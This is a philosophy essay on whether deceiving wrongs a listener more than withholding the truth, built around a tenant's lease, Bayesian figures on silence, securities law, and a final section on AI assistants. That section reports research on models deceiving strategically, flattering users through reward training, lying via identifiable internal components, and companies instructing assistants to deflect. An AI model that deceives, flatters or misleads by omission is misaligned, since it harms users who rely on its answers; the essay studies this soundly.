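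Both philosophers therefore keep some asymmetry between deceiving and withholding, but neither can say that deceiving violates a person's agency while withholding is merely a missed opportunity to be kind.

If the difference between deceiving and withholding is one of strength, withholding something important can be worse than a petty deception. Wilson says it is wrong to deceive someone to get a better place in the queue for cinema tickets, and also wrong to withhold information that someone needs about an important matter because giving it might make one late for the film. He thinks the withholding may be the more serious wrong if the matter bears closely on that person's sense of herself or her main commitments.

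This is plausible, but it doesn't contradict the conclusion that deceiving wrongs a listener more *other things equal*. The deception in the queue concerns a trivial matter, while the silence concerns an important one. For a fair comparison, both should concern the same matter and have the same motive. The rival candidate might hear the job-seeker say that she will turn left at the station, when the interview is to the right. He can keep quiet or tell her that left is correct, and either way he exploits her mistake to get the job. Wilson describes manipulation as a willingness to usurp someone's control for one's own purposes, and the silent rival shows much the same willingness. So on Wilson's account the lie can be only somewhat worse, perhaps because it also discourages her from asking anyone else. Korsgaard's test gave a similar result for the adviser who stays silent to earn his commission.

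### Whether anyone in particular can claim the information

If deception and silence differ only in how strongly they wrong the listener, silence must still wrong her to some degree. But it is not obvious that a general duty to inform people is owed to anyone in particular. A promise clearly does create a duty to a particular person. In an example from *Directed Duties and Moral Repair* (Jonker 2020), someone who promises to help Stephanie move house owes that help to Stephanie.

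Imperfect duties seem to lack this direction. *Perfect and Imperfect Duty* (2022) describes three men stranded on separate rocks as the tide rises, and a rescuer who has time to reach only two of them. The rescuer must choose whom to save, so none of the three can claim that he must be saved. A person who knows useful things is always in a position similar to the rescuer's. Wilson says that we must set priorities among other people's needs for information, and that concern for our own agency means we don't have to spend all our time meeting them. If the speaker chooses whom to inform, a listener left uninformed may have no claim to be told.

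If that were so, the sharp asymmetry would return, because only the liar would wrong Ana, though the silent adviser might still do wrong by being unhelpful.

Wilson resists this by treating neglect as a failure of respect, which people owe to everyone, and not merely as a failure of beneficence. Bacin (2013), in *Kant on the Relation between Duties of Love and Duties of Respect*, suggests that Kant's own categories only partly support Wilson. Duties of love require a person to share other people's ends, while duties of respect require him to acknowledge them as moral beings without pursuing any of their ends for them. Telling Ana about the clause serves her particular plans, so it looks like a duty of love. But Bacin also argues that the two kinds of duty are connected, because nobody can recognise another person as a moral being and be wholly indifferent to her ends. On this reading, respect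 requires some concern for whether Ana knows, but it doesn't yet require anyone to tell her.

Stohr (2011), in *Kantian Beneficence and the Problem of Obligatory Aid*, shows how a ban on indifference can produce a definite obligation. She imagines driving home along a secluded road, with theatre tickets for the evening, and finding an elderly man unconscious at the wheel of his car. She plainly has to stop, even if she has already helped three such people that day. Stohr explains this by dividing beneficence into a wide duty to help people on some occasions and a narrow duty never to be indifferent to others as beings who set their own ends. The wide duty lets her choose when to help, but driving past would violate the narrow duty, which allows no such choice.

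The man in the car also differs from the three on the rocks because he is the only one who needs help, so it is natural to say that the driver owes him her help. De Kenessey (2019) similarly says that someone with a life preserver to hand has an obligation to a drowning person to throw it, and wrongs that person by failing to. *Perfect and Imperfect Duty* is more cautious. It allows that some particular obligations under an imperfect duty may leave no room for choice, but denies that imperfect duties to others correspond to rights.

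Wilson's duty is therefore too indefinite to give everyone a claim to everything useful that other people know. But circumstances can make it definite. If a speaker can see that his listener is about to act on a mistake about something that matters to her, and he has no competing demand, the duty no longer leaves him a choice about whether to tell her. If he stays silent, he shows indifference to her in particular, and she can complain of that even if she had no right to the information.

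### The lease under both accounts

Ana's position is closest to George's in the second version, since she already believes she can stay for two years. On Pallikkathayil's account, the adviser who confirms the rent and says nothing more has not interfered with that belief, unless convention makes it an adviser's job to mention such clauses. But he has a strong reason to correct the belief, because it bears on where Ana will live, and he needs a better excuse for staying silent than Jill does for not mentioning a train.

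The half-truth "it runs for two years" is interference, so it needs an even better excuse. The lie is also interference, and it breaks the adviser's word. Suppose he knows that the landlord is thinking of selling the building, and has promised not to tell anyone. That promise might justify answering "I would rather not go into that" when Ana asks about the landlord's plans, but it would not justify assuring her that the landlord has none. The promise gives the adviser no reason to keep quiet about the clause, because the clause is printed in her lease.

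Wilson would judge the silent adviser more severely. He gives information that bears on a person's main commitments priority over information that serves a passing whim, and a home for two years is closer to a main commitment. On his view, the adviser should mention the clause without being asked, and explain it if the legal wording is obscure. Wilson would also object if the adviser refused to discuss the clause. He defends refusals mainly where the information would help someone damage her own or another person's agency, and knowing about the clause would not help Ana do that. The case of Mary also does not justify an adviser who lies because he thinks Ana worries too much, since losing a flat, though a misfortune, would not destroy her capacity to run her life.

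Whether the adviser owed it to *Ana* to speak depends partly on his role. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues describe Connor, who notices that a draft contract gives him 17% of his new partner's profits when they had agreed on 16%. He points out the error, which they regard as more than a business partner could expect of him, though a friend would have been entitled to it. Ana's adviser has less excuse for silence than Connor would have had, because Connor is on the other side of the bargain, while Ana went to the adviser for help with hers. But she asked him only about the rent, so his role alone does not settle the matter. The strongest reason for singling her out is that he is sitting beside her, knows what she has missed, and can see that she is about to sign.

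## When silence gives a listener a false belief

The argument from rational agency assumes that withholding the truth leaves a listener's reasoning unchanged. That assumption is false if Ana signs a lease more confidently because her adviser has read it and raised no objection.

### Langton's cake

Langton argues against the assumption with a story about baking. She imagines making a cake with her friend Dora, an excellent cook who enjoys baking and is happy to help. But Langton secretly plans to serve the cake at a dinner where she hopes to seduce Dora's boyfriend, Otto. Dora has agreed to make a cake, but she can't agree to help with the seduction because she doesn't know about it. She has become a mere means to Langton's end, like the ingredients.

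Langton tells Dora nothing false. A lie would have served her worse, because saying that she had no designs on Otto would have made Dora start to wonder. Langton therefore concludes that the distinction Kant draws between lying and reticence in his letter to Herbert does not follow from his basic principles. Under the Formula of Humanity, it matters whether Herbert was trying to manage the man she loved and whether she deceived him, not whether she told him something false or left out something true. Langton also denies that telling the truth clears a speaker of wrongdoing. She points out that the Devil quotes the Psalms accurately when he tempts Jesus to throw himself off the temple.

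Mahon replies in *Kant and Maria von Herbert* that lying necessarily deceives, while reticence need not. Someone who lets another person remain ignorant of something is reticent without deceiving anybody, and may be acting permissibly. Mahon's claim about lying is too strong, since a listener may not believe the lie. But the possibility of leaving someone ignorant without deceiving them is enough to show that reticence and deception differ.

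Langton could accept this, because her example requires only that reticence sometimes deceives. It is less clear that the example shows even that. Most people take for granted that their friends are not pursuing their partners, so it is natural to suppose that Dora has a false belief about what she is doing. But suppose Langton had ordered the cake from a baker who happened to be Otto's girlfriend and never wondered what her customers did with their cakes. The baker would be ignorant of the plan without being mistaken about it. She could still complain, because Langton would be getting help that she would have refused to give if she had known about the plan.

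Mahon therefore answers the charge that reticence deceives, but not the charge that it uses people. By Korsgaard's test, too, the adviser who keeps quiet to earn his commission uses Ana. Such a silence can wrong her even if it doesn't change her reasoning. Whether it does change her reasoning depends on what she believes and why.

### Letting someone believe something false

Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, in *The Intent to Deceive* (1977), distinguish eight kinds of deception. In four of them the deceiver contributes causally to the state of the other person's beliefs, and in the other four he merely allows it. If the adviser means Ana to be mistaken or ignorant, he can deceive her by omission in these ways:

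- He lets her acquire a false belief. She reads the lease, says "so I'm safe for two years", and he lets the remark pass.
- He lets her keep a false belief that she brought with her.
- He lets her lose a true belief. She spotted the clause last week and has obviously forgotten it.
- He lets her go on without a true belief, because she has never thought about early termination.

Mahon would reject the last of these because it only lets someone remain ignorant. If deceiving means causing a false belief, making someone lose a true belief doesn't count either. Ana is worse informed than she was last week, but she has not come to believe anything false.

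The first two kinds are more plausible, but "allowing" covers too many people. A cleaner who has seen the lease on the landlord's desk and knows that Ana is about to sign it also allows her to keep her false belief, but nobody would say the cleaner has deceived her.

Schauer and Zeckhauser (2009), in *Paltering*, describe some cases that fall between the cleaner's and the liar's. They use the old word "paltering" for misleading people without saying anything literally false, and they include some failures to correct a mistake. People who are mistaken for someone famous sometimes get better service and let the mistake stand. One of the two writers makes furniture, and his friends know it. When a friend admires the shop-bought desk in his office and he says "thank you", the friend leaves thinking that he built it.

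The furniture maker is more to blame than the lookalike. His friend would expect him to correct an undeserved compliment, and so can reasonably treat his thanks as confirmation. A waiter who mistakes a customer for an actor has usually not given her a similar chance to correct him.

Sometimes a listener deliberately arranges for silence to have a meaning. If Ana says "stop me if there's anything nasty in here" and the adviser agrees, then by keeping quiet as she turns the pages of the lease, he comes very close to saying that there is nothing nasty in it. Fallis thinks that in this sort of context, not speaking can even be a lie.

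*Conversational silence reconsidered* (Klieber 2024) distinguishes literal silence, in which someone says nothing, from silence by omission, in which he speaks but leaves out a particular thing. The adviser who lets Ana's remark pass is literally silent, while the one who confirms the rent is silent by omission. Because the second adviser has spoken about the lease, Ana may suppose that he has said all there is to say about it.

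### "I would have heard about it by now"

The American epistemologist Sanford Goldberg examines how people reason from silence in *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). Such reasoning is often sound. In a piece for the Illinois Times, he gives the example of a sports fan who worries that her team will trade its star player, hears no news of a trade, and concludes that it hasn't happened yet. But he also describes a friend who denied that extreme world poverty had fallen sharply over two decades, saying he would have heard about it. Poverty had fallen, but news outlets had given the decline little coverage.

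Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, report five conditions that Goldberg thinks make a belief based on a source's silence reliable. The person must rely on the source. The source must reliably find out about matters of this kind and report them. It must have had enough time to do so and have reported nothing. The person must also be in a position to receive any report it makes.

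Ana's case seems to meet most of these conditions. She relies on an adviser sitting beside her, he has had time to finish the page, he has not mentioned a break clause, and she would hear him if he did. It is less clear that he reliably reports what he finds. If he does, she has good evidence that there is no such clause. Pedersen and Kallestrup argue that when a source is reliable in this way, the lack of good evidence for a claim is good evidence against it.

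A deceiver can exploit this kind of reasoning without speaking. *Deception in Morality and Law* (Alexander and Sherwin 2003) quotes a Chinese story about Chu-ko Liang, a commander trapped in a city with few troops. He had his soldiers lower their banners, silence their drums, open all four gates, and have the streets swept. The quiet, open city misled the enemy general only because he expected a defended city to look and sound like one. He suspected an ambush and marched away.

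### The lease in numbers

How much Ana should conclude from the adviser's silence depends on how likely she thinks he would be to speak. Suppose she no longer takes two secure years for granted and thinks there is a 20% chance that the lease contains a break clause. Suppose also that the adviser never reports a clause that isn't there, and that he would mention a real one with probability *m*.

If there is no clause, he will certainly say nothing about one. If there is a clause, he will say nothing with probability 1 − *m*. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, her estimate after his silence should be

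0.2 × (1 − *m*) ÷ [0.2 × (1 − *m*) + 0.8].

It may be easier to picture 1,000 such leases, of which 200 contain a break clause.

| Chance that he would mention a real clause | Leases on which he says nothing | Clauses among those leases | Ana's estimate after his silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 900 | 100 | 11.1% |
| 0.9 | 820 | 20 | 2.4% |
| 0.99 | 802 | 2 | 0.25% |

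If Ana expects nothing from the adviser, his silence does not change her estimate, as the argument from rational agency assumes. If she expects him to speak, his silence is evidence, and it can be as persuasive as an assurance. Suppose an adviser always says "he cannot end it early" when that is true, and says it falsely in one of every hundred cases where there is a clause. After hearing him say so, Ana should again put the chance of a clause at 0.25%. So silence is not inherently weaker evidence than speech.

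Now suppose Ana assumes her adviser would mention a real break clause nine times out of ten, when he would do so only half the time. If he says nothing, she will calculate correctly from that assumption and put the chance of a clause at 2.4%, when 11.1% is warranted. Over the 900 leases on which he says nothing, she would expect about 22 break clauses, but there would be 100.

Where she got that opinion matters. If he advertises a full check of every lease, he gave it to her. If she asked a friend who is good with numbers to look at the rent, and hoped he would read the rest, the mistake is largely her own. With an unfamiliar source, such as an AI system, she may have very little to base an estimate on.

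Even a well-founded figure can mislead her. Suppose that advisers like hers do mention nine clauses out of ten, and that hers has read this one and says nothing. Her estimate falls from 20% to 2.4%, whereas a warning would have raised it to 100%. She has made no mistake, but her adviser has taken advantage of a reputation for speaking up. If he knows that she is relying on it, he can hardly say that he did not interfere with her reasoning.

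He could prevent this without revealing the clause. If he said, "I'm only advising you on the rent, so get someone else to check the rest," Ana would go back to 20%, because she would no longer treat his silence as evidence about the clause. Mahon defends this kind of reticence, though Ana might still complain that it was unhelpful.

Silence changes little for a listener who is already confident. If Ana begins by thinking a clause 1% likely, and assumes her adviser would mention it nine times out of ten if it existed, her estimate falls to about 0.1% when he says nothing. His silence creates hardly any false belief, though it may keep one in place if she was waiting to hear from him before relying on it.

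Silence should sometimes make Ana more suspicious. Suppose the landlord's agent would never mention a break clause if the lease had one, but half the time would advertise that it had none. His silence should then raise her estimate of the chance that the lease has one from 20% to 33%. If her own adviser is secretly taking a commission from the landlord, his silence may warrant the same suspicion, but she will take it as reassurance.

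### What people infer from silence, and what speakers expect

People seem to take account of a silent speaker's motives when they know them. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* (Young, Madsen and Yousefi, 2023) begins by contrasting two cases in which evidence is missing. Bertrand Russell observed that nobody could detect a small enough teapot orbiting the sun, so we can't infer from the lack of evidence whether one exists. But if someone accuses a partner of having an affair and the partner says nothing, the silence is strong evidence of guilt, because an innocent partner would probably have denied it.

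In their main experiment, 325 British participants read eight dialogues about a politician who ignored a question about whether his government's tax reforms had worked. The researchers varied whether "yes" would have been a welcome or an embarrassing answer, and whether the politician was the finance minister or a junior member with no connection to finance. They also varied whether the question came from a journalist in the street or in a parliament where lying was illegal. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, what someone who heard about the silence ought to believe.

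Participants took the politician's silence as a sign that what he would have liked to say was false. They drew this conclusion more strongly when he was a minister, who would know the facts, and when he was silent in parliament, where he could not safely lie. A Bayesian model, using assumptions supplied by 49 other participants, accounted for 98% of the variation between the eight average ratings. However, eight averages are not many, and the participants were judging what somebody else should think.

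In these dialogues the politician hears a question and visibly ignores it. Ana's adviser is in an easier position if she never asks about early termination, because then she has no particular moment at which to notice his silence.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested whether people are suspicious enough of someone who has a reason to hide bad news. Disclosure theory's standard prediction is that silence should hide very little. Suppose a product comes in five equally common qualities, from 1 to 5, and sellers can reveal the quality or keep quiet, but cannot lie. If every seller kept quiet, buyers would expect a 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 would do better to reveal it. Buyers would then expect a 2 from a silent seller, so sellers with a 3 would reveal it too. Sellers with a 2 would do the same, until only those with a 1 kept quiet and buyers knew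 that silence meant a 1.

People played the game differently in the laboratory. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, but many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they had not been told, unless they had repeated feedback. The amount senders withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to act, and these expectations were accurate on average.

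This is awkward for the view that a silent speaker merely leaves people to their own reasoning. The senders had said nothing false, yet many receivers thought too well of what the senders were withholding, and the senders foresaw how they would respond. One could answer that the receivers should have worked out what a silent sender was likely to be hiding. That seems fair in a simple game but less fair to Ana, who may not know about her adviser's commission and signs a lease too rarely to learn from experience what advisers leave out.

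A third set of experiments tested how speakers choose between misleading people and telling them nothing useful. In *A cognitive analysis of deception without lying*, Ransom, Voorspoels and colleagues (2017) first gave 96 psychology students seven scenarios in which they had a motive to hide something. In one, a man comes home from Las Vegas having won $2,000 at poker and lost $4,500 at other games, and his wife asks whether he gambled. Students chose the full truth in 37% of their responses, an outright lie in 10%, a misleading truth such as "I won $2000 playing Poker" in 37%, and an uninformative reply in only 15%.

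The researchers suggest that uninformative replies are unpopular because they arouse suspicion. If the man answers his wife by asking where they should go for dinner, she will probably guess. The researchers tested this with a game in which a pirate has to give an explorer a hint about which of four treasure maps is genuine. The pirate may not lie, but can choose a helpful, misleading or uninformative hint.

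The 120 students who played the pirate became less willing to mislead as the misleading hint gave away more of the truth. Changing the number of deceivers in the pirate's crew, which was meant to suggest how suspicious the explorer would be, made no clear difference. In a second experiment, with a final sample of 76 adults, the researchers told participants whether the explorer thought the hint came from a teammate or an opponent. Participants chose the misleading hint far more often when he thought it came from a teammate. Overall, participants still chose the uninformative hint most often.

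These results concern what speakers choose to say, since Ransom and colleagues used an imaginary explorer and did not measure anyone's false beliefs. But they fit the difference between a half-truth and an open refusal. Ana would be on her guard if the adviser said "I would rather not go into that." By saying "It runs for two years," the adviser takes advantage of her trust, and the more she trusts the adviser, the better the half-truth works.

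### Half-truths and pure omissions in law

American securities law distinguishes half-truths from silence. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), an investor complained that Macquarie had not disclosed how much of its subsidiary's storage business depended on No. 6 fuel oil, which had a declining market. Item 303, a disclosure regulation, requires companies to report known trends that are likely to affect their business. Rule 10b-5(b) forbids false statements and omissions that make "statements made" misleading. The U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that investors cannot sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over a failure to disclose what Item 303 requires, unless the omission makes something the company did say misleading.

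In this case, the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished pure omissions from half-truths. A pure omission is silence to which the circumstances give no "particular meaning" (quoted in Cleary Gottlieb, *Supreme Court Rejects Private Cause of Action for "Pure Omissions"*). Half-truths "state the truth only so far as it goes" and leave out critical qualifications (quoted in Baker and Dikkers 2024, *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab*). In the Court's example, a child eats a whole cake. If he doesn't tell his parents, that is a pure omission, but if he tells them that he had dessert, it is a half-truth.

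By these definitions, "it runs for two years" is still a half-truth, but "the rent is correct" is harder to classify. If she asked only about the rent, the clause doesn't qualify the answer. If she asked, "Is this lease all right?", the same words suggest that he has checked the lease and found nothing wrong.

Under the Court's definition, a silence is not a pure omission if the circumstances give it meaning. An investor might argue that a report's silence about such trends has meaning because companies must report them and usually do, so she may take the silence to mean that there are none. Ana reasons the same way when she assumes that her adviser would mention nine clauses out of ten. The Court did not accept that breaking a duty to disclose is enough to make silence misleading under this rule, but it relied on the rule's wording, which requires a statement.

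The decision was also narrow. Kramer Levin's *Supreme Court Resolves Circuit Split* explains that the federal regulator can still prosecute companies that break its disclosure rules. The Court did not say what counts as a statement, or whether other parts of Rule 10b-5 cover pure omissions. So the case gives little support to the view that silence cannot deceive.

The law is stricter with fiduciaries, such as trustees and solicitors, who must act in someone else's interest. According to the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, a person who fails to disclose a fact he has a duty to disclose in a business transaction can be as liable as if he had denied it. A fiduciary relationship is one source of that duty, and without one, silence is often lawful. In *Chiarella v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a printer who identified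 companies about to receive takeover bids from documents he was handling, then bought their shares. He had no duty to tell the sellers because they had not placed any trust in him.

The fiduciary rule fits the calculation about Ana's lease. A client expects her solicitor to mention a dangerous clause, and is entitled to, so his silence may reassure her as much as a denial would. The law may treat the adviser's silence much like the lie if he is Ana's solicitor and she hired him to check the whole lease, but it probably won't if he is a friend who offered to look at the rent.

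However, legal rules are an imperfect guide to what a speaker does to a listener, because courts must also consider proof and cost. Schauer and Zeckhauser suspect that the law tolerates much paltering mainly because it is hard to prove. Alexander and Sherwin find that the law condemns deception in general terms, but its detailed rules often permit it. They suggest that regulation may cost too much, that disapproval and loss of reputation may work better, or that some deception may be beneficial. A silence that the law permitted for any of these reasons could still mislead Ana just as much.

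### The conditions under which silence deceives

The examples and the calculation suggest that an adviser's silence deceives Ana when four conditions hold:

1. She has a false belief about the lease, and is not merely ignorant.
2. She holds that belief, or holds it more firmly, because he has said nothing.
3. She has good reason to expect that he would have spoken if the belief were false.
4. He knows, or should know, that she is relying on him in this way.

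The first condition excludes Mahon's cases of ignorance, and the second excludes the cleaner, whose silence Ana has never noticed. Philosophers who think all deception is intentional will want a stricter fourth condition, requiring that the adviser keep quiet in order to maintain Ana's belief. On Shiffrin's view, it is enough that he should have known better.

The third condition is the most open to dispute, because nothing like it applies to lies. If the landlord's agent tells Ana an absurd lie and she believes it, he has deceived her, however foolish she was. Suppose she naively thinks landlords' agents always warn tenants about bad clauses, and he notices this and keeps quiet. It seems better to say that he exploits her mistake, as Langton exploits the baker's ignorance, than that he deceives her, unless he did something to encourage the mistake. One could say that he deceives her even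 without encouraging it, since he foresees her mistake and profits from it. But if any expectation were enough to make silence deceptive, people could turn others into deceivers just by expecting too much of them.

The remaining difference between lying and silence is that a liar gives the listener a new reason to believe something false, while a silent speaker can mislead her only if she already expects him to speak. Unless he created that expectation, he is less responsible than a liar for what she comes to believe, but he is still partly responsible if he knows about the expectation and takes advantage of it.

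The premise that withholding leaves a listener's reasoning unchanged is therefore true only of silences that do not meet these conditions. It probably holds for most silences between strangers, but for fewer between an adviser and a client. In the original case, the adviser confirms the rent while Ana assumes that she can stay for two years. He deceives her if she is waiting to see whether he objects to anything before she signs, but if she would have signed just as confidently without him, he leaves her mistaken without deceiving her.

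## Whether the accounts apply when the speaker is an AI

Suppose Ana has no human adviser, so she uploads her lease to an AI assistant and asks it to check the rent. The assistant runs on a large language model, a program trained to produce text by predicting the next word in a huge body of human writing, which its developer then adjusted using feedback from people. It can give her any of the adviser's four responses, and she may end up with the same false belief about early termination. But the arguments so far have assumed a human speaker, and each relies on the speaker having something that an AI may lack.

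On Korsgaard's account, a liar makes the listener serve an end she hasn't chosen, so the speaker must have ends. On Shiffrin's account, a liar misrepresents what he believes and has a reason for doing so, so the speaker must have beliefs and act for reasons. Pallikkathayil's duty of doxastic concern and her separate duty not to lie both apply only to a speaker who can owe duties.

A speaker can have beliefs and goals without being fully able to owe a listener the truth. A three-year-old who blames the dog for a broken vase is misrepresenting what she believes, and her goal is to avoid a scolding. But it would be odd for her parents to feel wronged as they would by an adult, because she is only beginning to be someone who can owe them the truth. So even if an AI has beliefs and goals, it doesn't follow that it can wrong a listener by deceiving her.

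### The AI as the wrongdoer

One could still try to keep the accounts as they are by saying that the assistant itself wrongs her. A common objection is that the assistant cannot assert anything. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) sets out the argument that assertion is intentional speech, which comes from a speaker's decisions and beliefs, and that it is not obvious that language models have, or ever will have, decisions or beliefs. On this view, an assistant that outputs "he cannot end it early" has only "quasi-asserted" it. The paper also suggests a reply, which is that for passing on knowledge, it may be enough that some state carrying information reliably causes the sentence, whether or not that state counts as a belief.

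The reply explains how Ana could learn about her lease from the assistant and how the assistant could mislead her, but not how it could wrong her. A petrol gauge passes on information in much the same way, and a driver misled by a gauge stuck at half full hasn't been wronged by it.

Shiffrin's theory has a further gap when the speaker is an AI, because it starts from people's need to know one another's minds. Ana may want to know what a human adviser thinks when she asks him whether the flat is a bargain, but when she asks the assistant, she mostly wants to know about the flat. The gap is smaller when she asks about the assistant itself. If it has searched listings for her overnight, asking it may be her only practical way to find out which flats it rejected and why.

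*The Polite Liar* (2025) takes the opposite view and treats models as already making assertions. In its example, a model without access to a calendar answers, "The meeting is at 3 PM." The model claims knowledge it doesn't have and leads the user to rely on the answer. The paper attributes such answers to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which developers reward a model for answers that human raters prefer. It argues that this method makes models polite to people and indifferent to truth.

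If the model has no belief about the meeting, its answer is not a lie on Shiffrin's definition. The closest human case is an adviser who answers a question about the lease without having read the lease. He wrongs Ana because he could have read it and should have known she would rely on him. We could say the same of the model only if it, too, is the kind of thing that ought to have checked.

Whether Korsgaard's account applies depends on how the false statement came about. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of cases, distinguishes strategic deception, in which a system deceives because it has reasoned that this will promote a goal, from three less clear-cut kinds. In these, a system tells users what they want to hear, copies common mistakes from its training data, or gives systematically inaccurate explanations of its own behaviour. Only strategic deception plainly involves an end. An assistant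 that calls Ana's lease excellent because its training rewarded agreeable answers may have no plan for her, and one that repeats a common mistake about tenancy law is even less likely to have one.

### Evidence about what models represent and what they state

*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) distinguishes lying from hallucination, in which a model confidently invents facts, and looks for the difference inside models. The researchers studied short answers, longer replies and conversations of several turns. They searched for individual components and broader patterns of internal activity responsible for dishonest answers, and found ways to reduce lying by altering them. They warn that reversing these adjustments could make a model lie more.

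If a model's lying depends on particular components, the model plausibly represents one thing as true and states another. That would give Shiffrin's account something like a misrepresented belief, but it would not show that the model has a motive. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, expects that researchers may soon agree on how to determine what a model "really believes", but he thinks attributing desires or intentions to a model looks significantly harder. Korsgaard's account depends most on desires and intentions.

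Other research tests whether models understand what a speaker commits herself to by asserting something. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" can be true, even though nobody can sensibly say it. The usual explanation is that anyone who asserts something represents herself as believing it. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 language models on such sentences. They gave each of 200 statements a Moorean ending ("but I don't believe that"), an ordinary one ("but that's okay") and a contradictory one ("but it isn't"). They told the models that someone had sincerely said the sentence, and asked whether it made sense. Overall, the models accepted Moorean sentences less often than ordinary ones and more often than contradictions, as people do.

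In another version, a teacher asks Robin to read a line from a worksheet and add a comment, and she says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." This makes sense, because someone who reads a line aloud does not vouch for it. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, they accepted the Moorean sentence 53 percentage points more often in this setting than when Robin asserted it. Acceptance rose by only 6 points for the ordinary sentence and fell by 4 points for a Moorean sentence that was not on the worksheet. Without step-by-step reasoning, acceptance rose by 40, 15 and 10 points respectively, so the contrast was smaller but still clear.

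So most of the models distinguished asserting from reciting, but they did not seem to do so by thinking about speakers. Zheng and colleagues asked each model what it could say in various situations, including one where the evidence supports a claim that the speaker nevertheless disbelieves. In that situation, the models would only deny the claim. But when asked separately what situation a speaker of the Moorean sentence might be in, they included this one, even though they would not have said the sentence there themselves. Some had apparently recognised a textbook puzzle. Qwen models and Anthropic's Claude Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models treat the paradox as a "fact about sentences" rather than a "requirement on speakers".

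Shiffrin's account depends on the requirement on speakers. A model that has learned only which sentences sound wrong may not be holding itself to sincerity when it answers Ana. But many people who can lie would do badly at the researchers' task. The experiments also concern what Robin may say. They don't compare a model's own answers with what it represents as true, so they can't show whether any of those answers was sincere.

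### The company behind the assistant

If the assistant can't wrong Ana, perhaps the company that built it can, or the company that put it on a website. This is most plausible when the company orders the deception. Suppose a letting agency instructs its assistant to tell every tenant that landlords cannot end leases early. The agency has an aim, knows that the statement is false, and can certainly owe its customers a duty, so it lies to Ana through the assistant as it might through a leaflet.

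OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has written this division of responsibility into its rules, so that the model obeys the developer and the developer answers for the deception. The October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, gives the example of a developer who has built a chatbot called Fred on GPT-4 and doesn't want users to know (OpenAI 2025). The developer tells the chatbot to deflect questions about the underlying model or claim not to know. OpenAI approves the reply "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred", but warns that developers who use its models to mislead others may be breaking its usage policies.

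A human adviser could not pass on responsibility so easily. If his employer told him to lie to Ana and he did, both would have wronged her. So the rule about Fred is easier to defend if an assistant is like a leaflet than if it is like an employee. But elsewhere in the same document, OpenAI compares the assistant to a customer-service agent and a "high-integrity employee".

Shiffrin has considered another kind of speaker that is not a thinker, the commercial company. She argues that a company has no identity of its own as an autonomous thinker. Its speech also does not come from members who deliberate freely about all the reasons that apply to them, because the pursuit of profit and competitive pressure limit and skew what it can say. She concludes that such companies do not share in the fundamental right to free speech. The press and voluntary associations are not thinkers either, but she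 thinks their speech is closely connected to the needs of people who are.

This argument concerns what protection a company's speech deserves, not whether a company can deceive its customers, so the letting agency couldn't use it as an excuse. Similarly, if an AI assistant is not a thinker, that seems to weaken any claim it might have to speak or keep silent as it likes, but not Ana's claim to accurate answers.

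The comparison fails in one respect, because somebody usually writes or approves what a company tells the public, whereas the sentence an assistant produces for Ana may reach her without anyone at the company seeing it. Tarsney gives the example of a political campaign that sends voters individual messages written by a language model. Some may be false without anyone on the campaign staff knowing or intending it.

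Shiffrin's idea of negligent deception fits these cases better than Korsgaard's account. Suppose a company knows that its assistant wrongly reassures one tenant in 500 about early termination, and a million tenants use it. The company can expect to mislead about 2,000 of them, though it can't say which. A driver whose brakes fail has a complaint against a careless manufacturer who has never heard of him. Ana's complaint against the company seems to be of the same kind, even if the company pleads that it did nothing to her in particular.

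This complaint differs from the one with which the argument from rational agency began, because the company has only taken too little care over a belief that it invited her to base on its product. The company could fail in the same way if the assistant confirmed her rent but overlooked the clause. If a company tested its assistant for false statements but never for dangerous omissions, tenants who lost their flats because of an omission would have nearly as good a complaint as those who received a false answer. So when nobody intends the deception, a company may still wrong its users, but the difference between deceiving them and withholding the truth from them becomes much smaller.

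Many cases fall between an order to lie and mere carelessness. *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* (Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig, 2026) describes deception that companies build into default settings, automatic suggestions and the flow of conversation. It borrows the phrase "banal deception" from Simone Natale, who stresses that users take part in deceiving themselves. Suppose a company makes its assistant routinely say "I've gone through everything for you" because customers like to hear it. No one planned for Ana to misunderstand her lease, but someone chose the remark for its effect on people like her. She may be partly responsible for believing it, but the company can't put much of the blame on her if it designed the assistant to encourage that belief.

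### A definition from the listener's side

Tarsney avoids the question of what an AI has in mind. He calls a statement deceptive with respect to a question if it tends to move the listener's beliefs about that question further from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, where she has all the available relevant information and has had enough time to think about it. He defines manipulation similarly, with choices in place of beliefs.

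He favors a new definition because it is controversial whether AI systems have beliefs and intentions, and because a system that can persuade people to buy a harmful product is dangerous whatever is going on inside it. He also thinks that AI should meet a stricter standard than people do. We tolerate a car manufacturer advertising a safety award without mentioning that a rival won a more credible one, because people expect this of advertisers and are about equally good at persuading each other. But AI systems can tailor such messages to millions of people at once, and may become much better at misleading them without saying anything false.

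The earlier lease figures illustrate the definition. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 20% chance that her lease contains a break clause. If she had time to study the clause, she would be nearly certain. A trusted assurance that "he cannot end it early" might lower her estimate to 0.25%, which is further from the truth, so it is deceptive. An assistant that confirms the rent but doesn't mention the clause also deceives her if she expects it to mention nine out of ten such clauses, because her estimate falls to 2.4%. If she expects it to check only the rent, her estimate stays at 20% and it has not deceived her. If it openly refuses to answer, her estimate will probably stay the same or rise.

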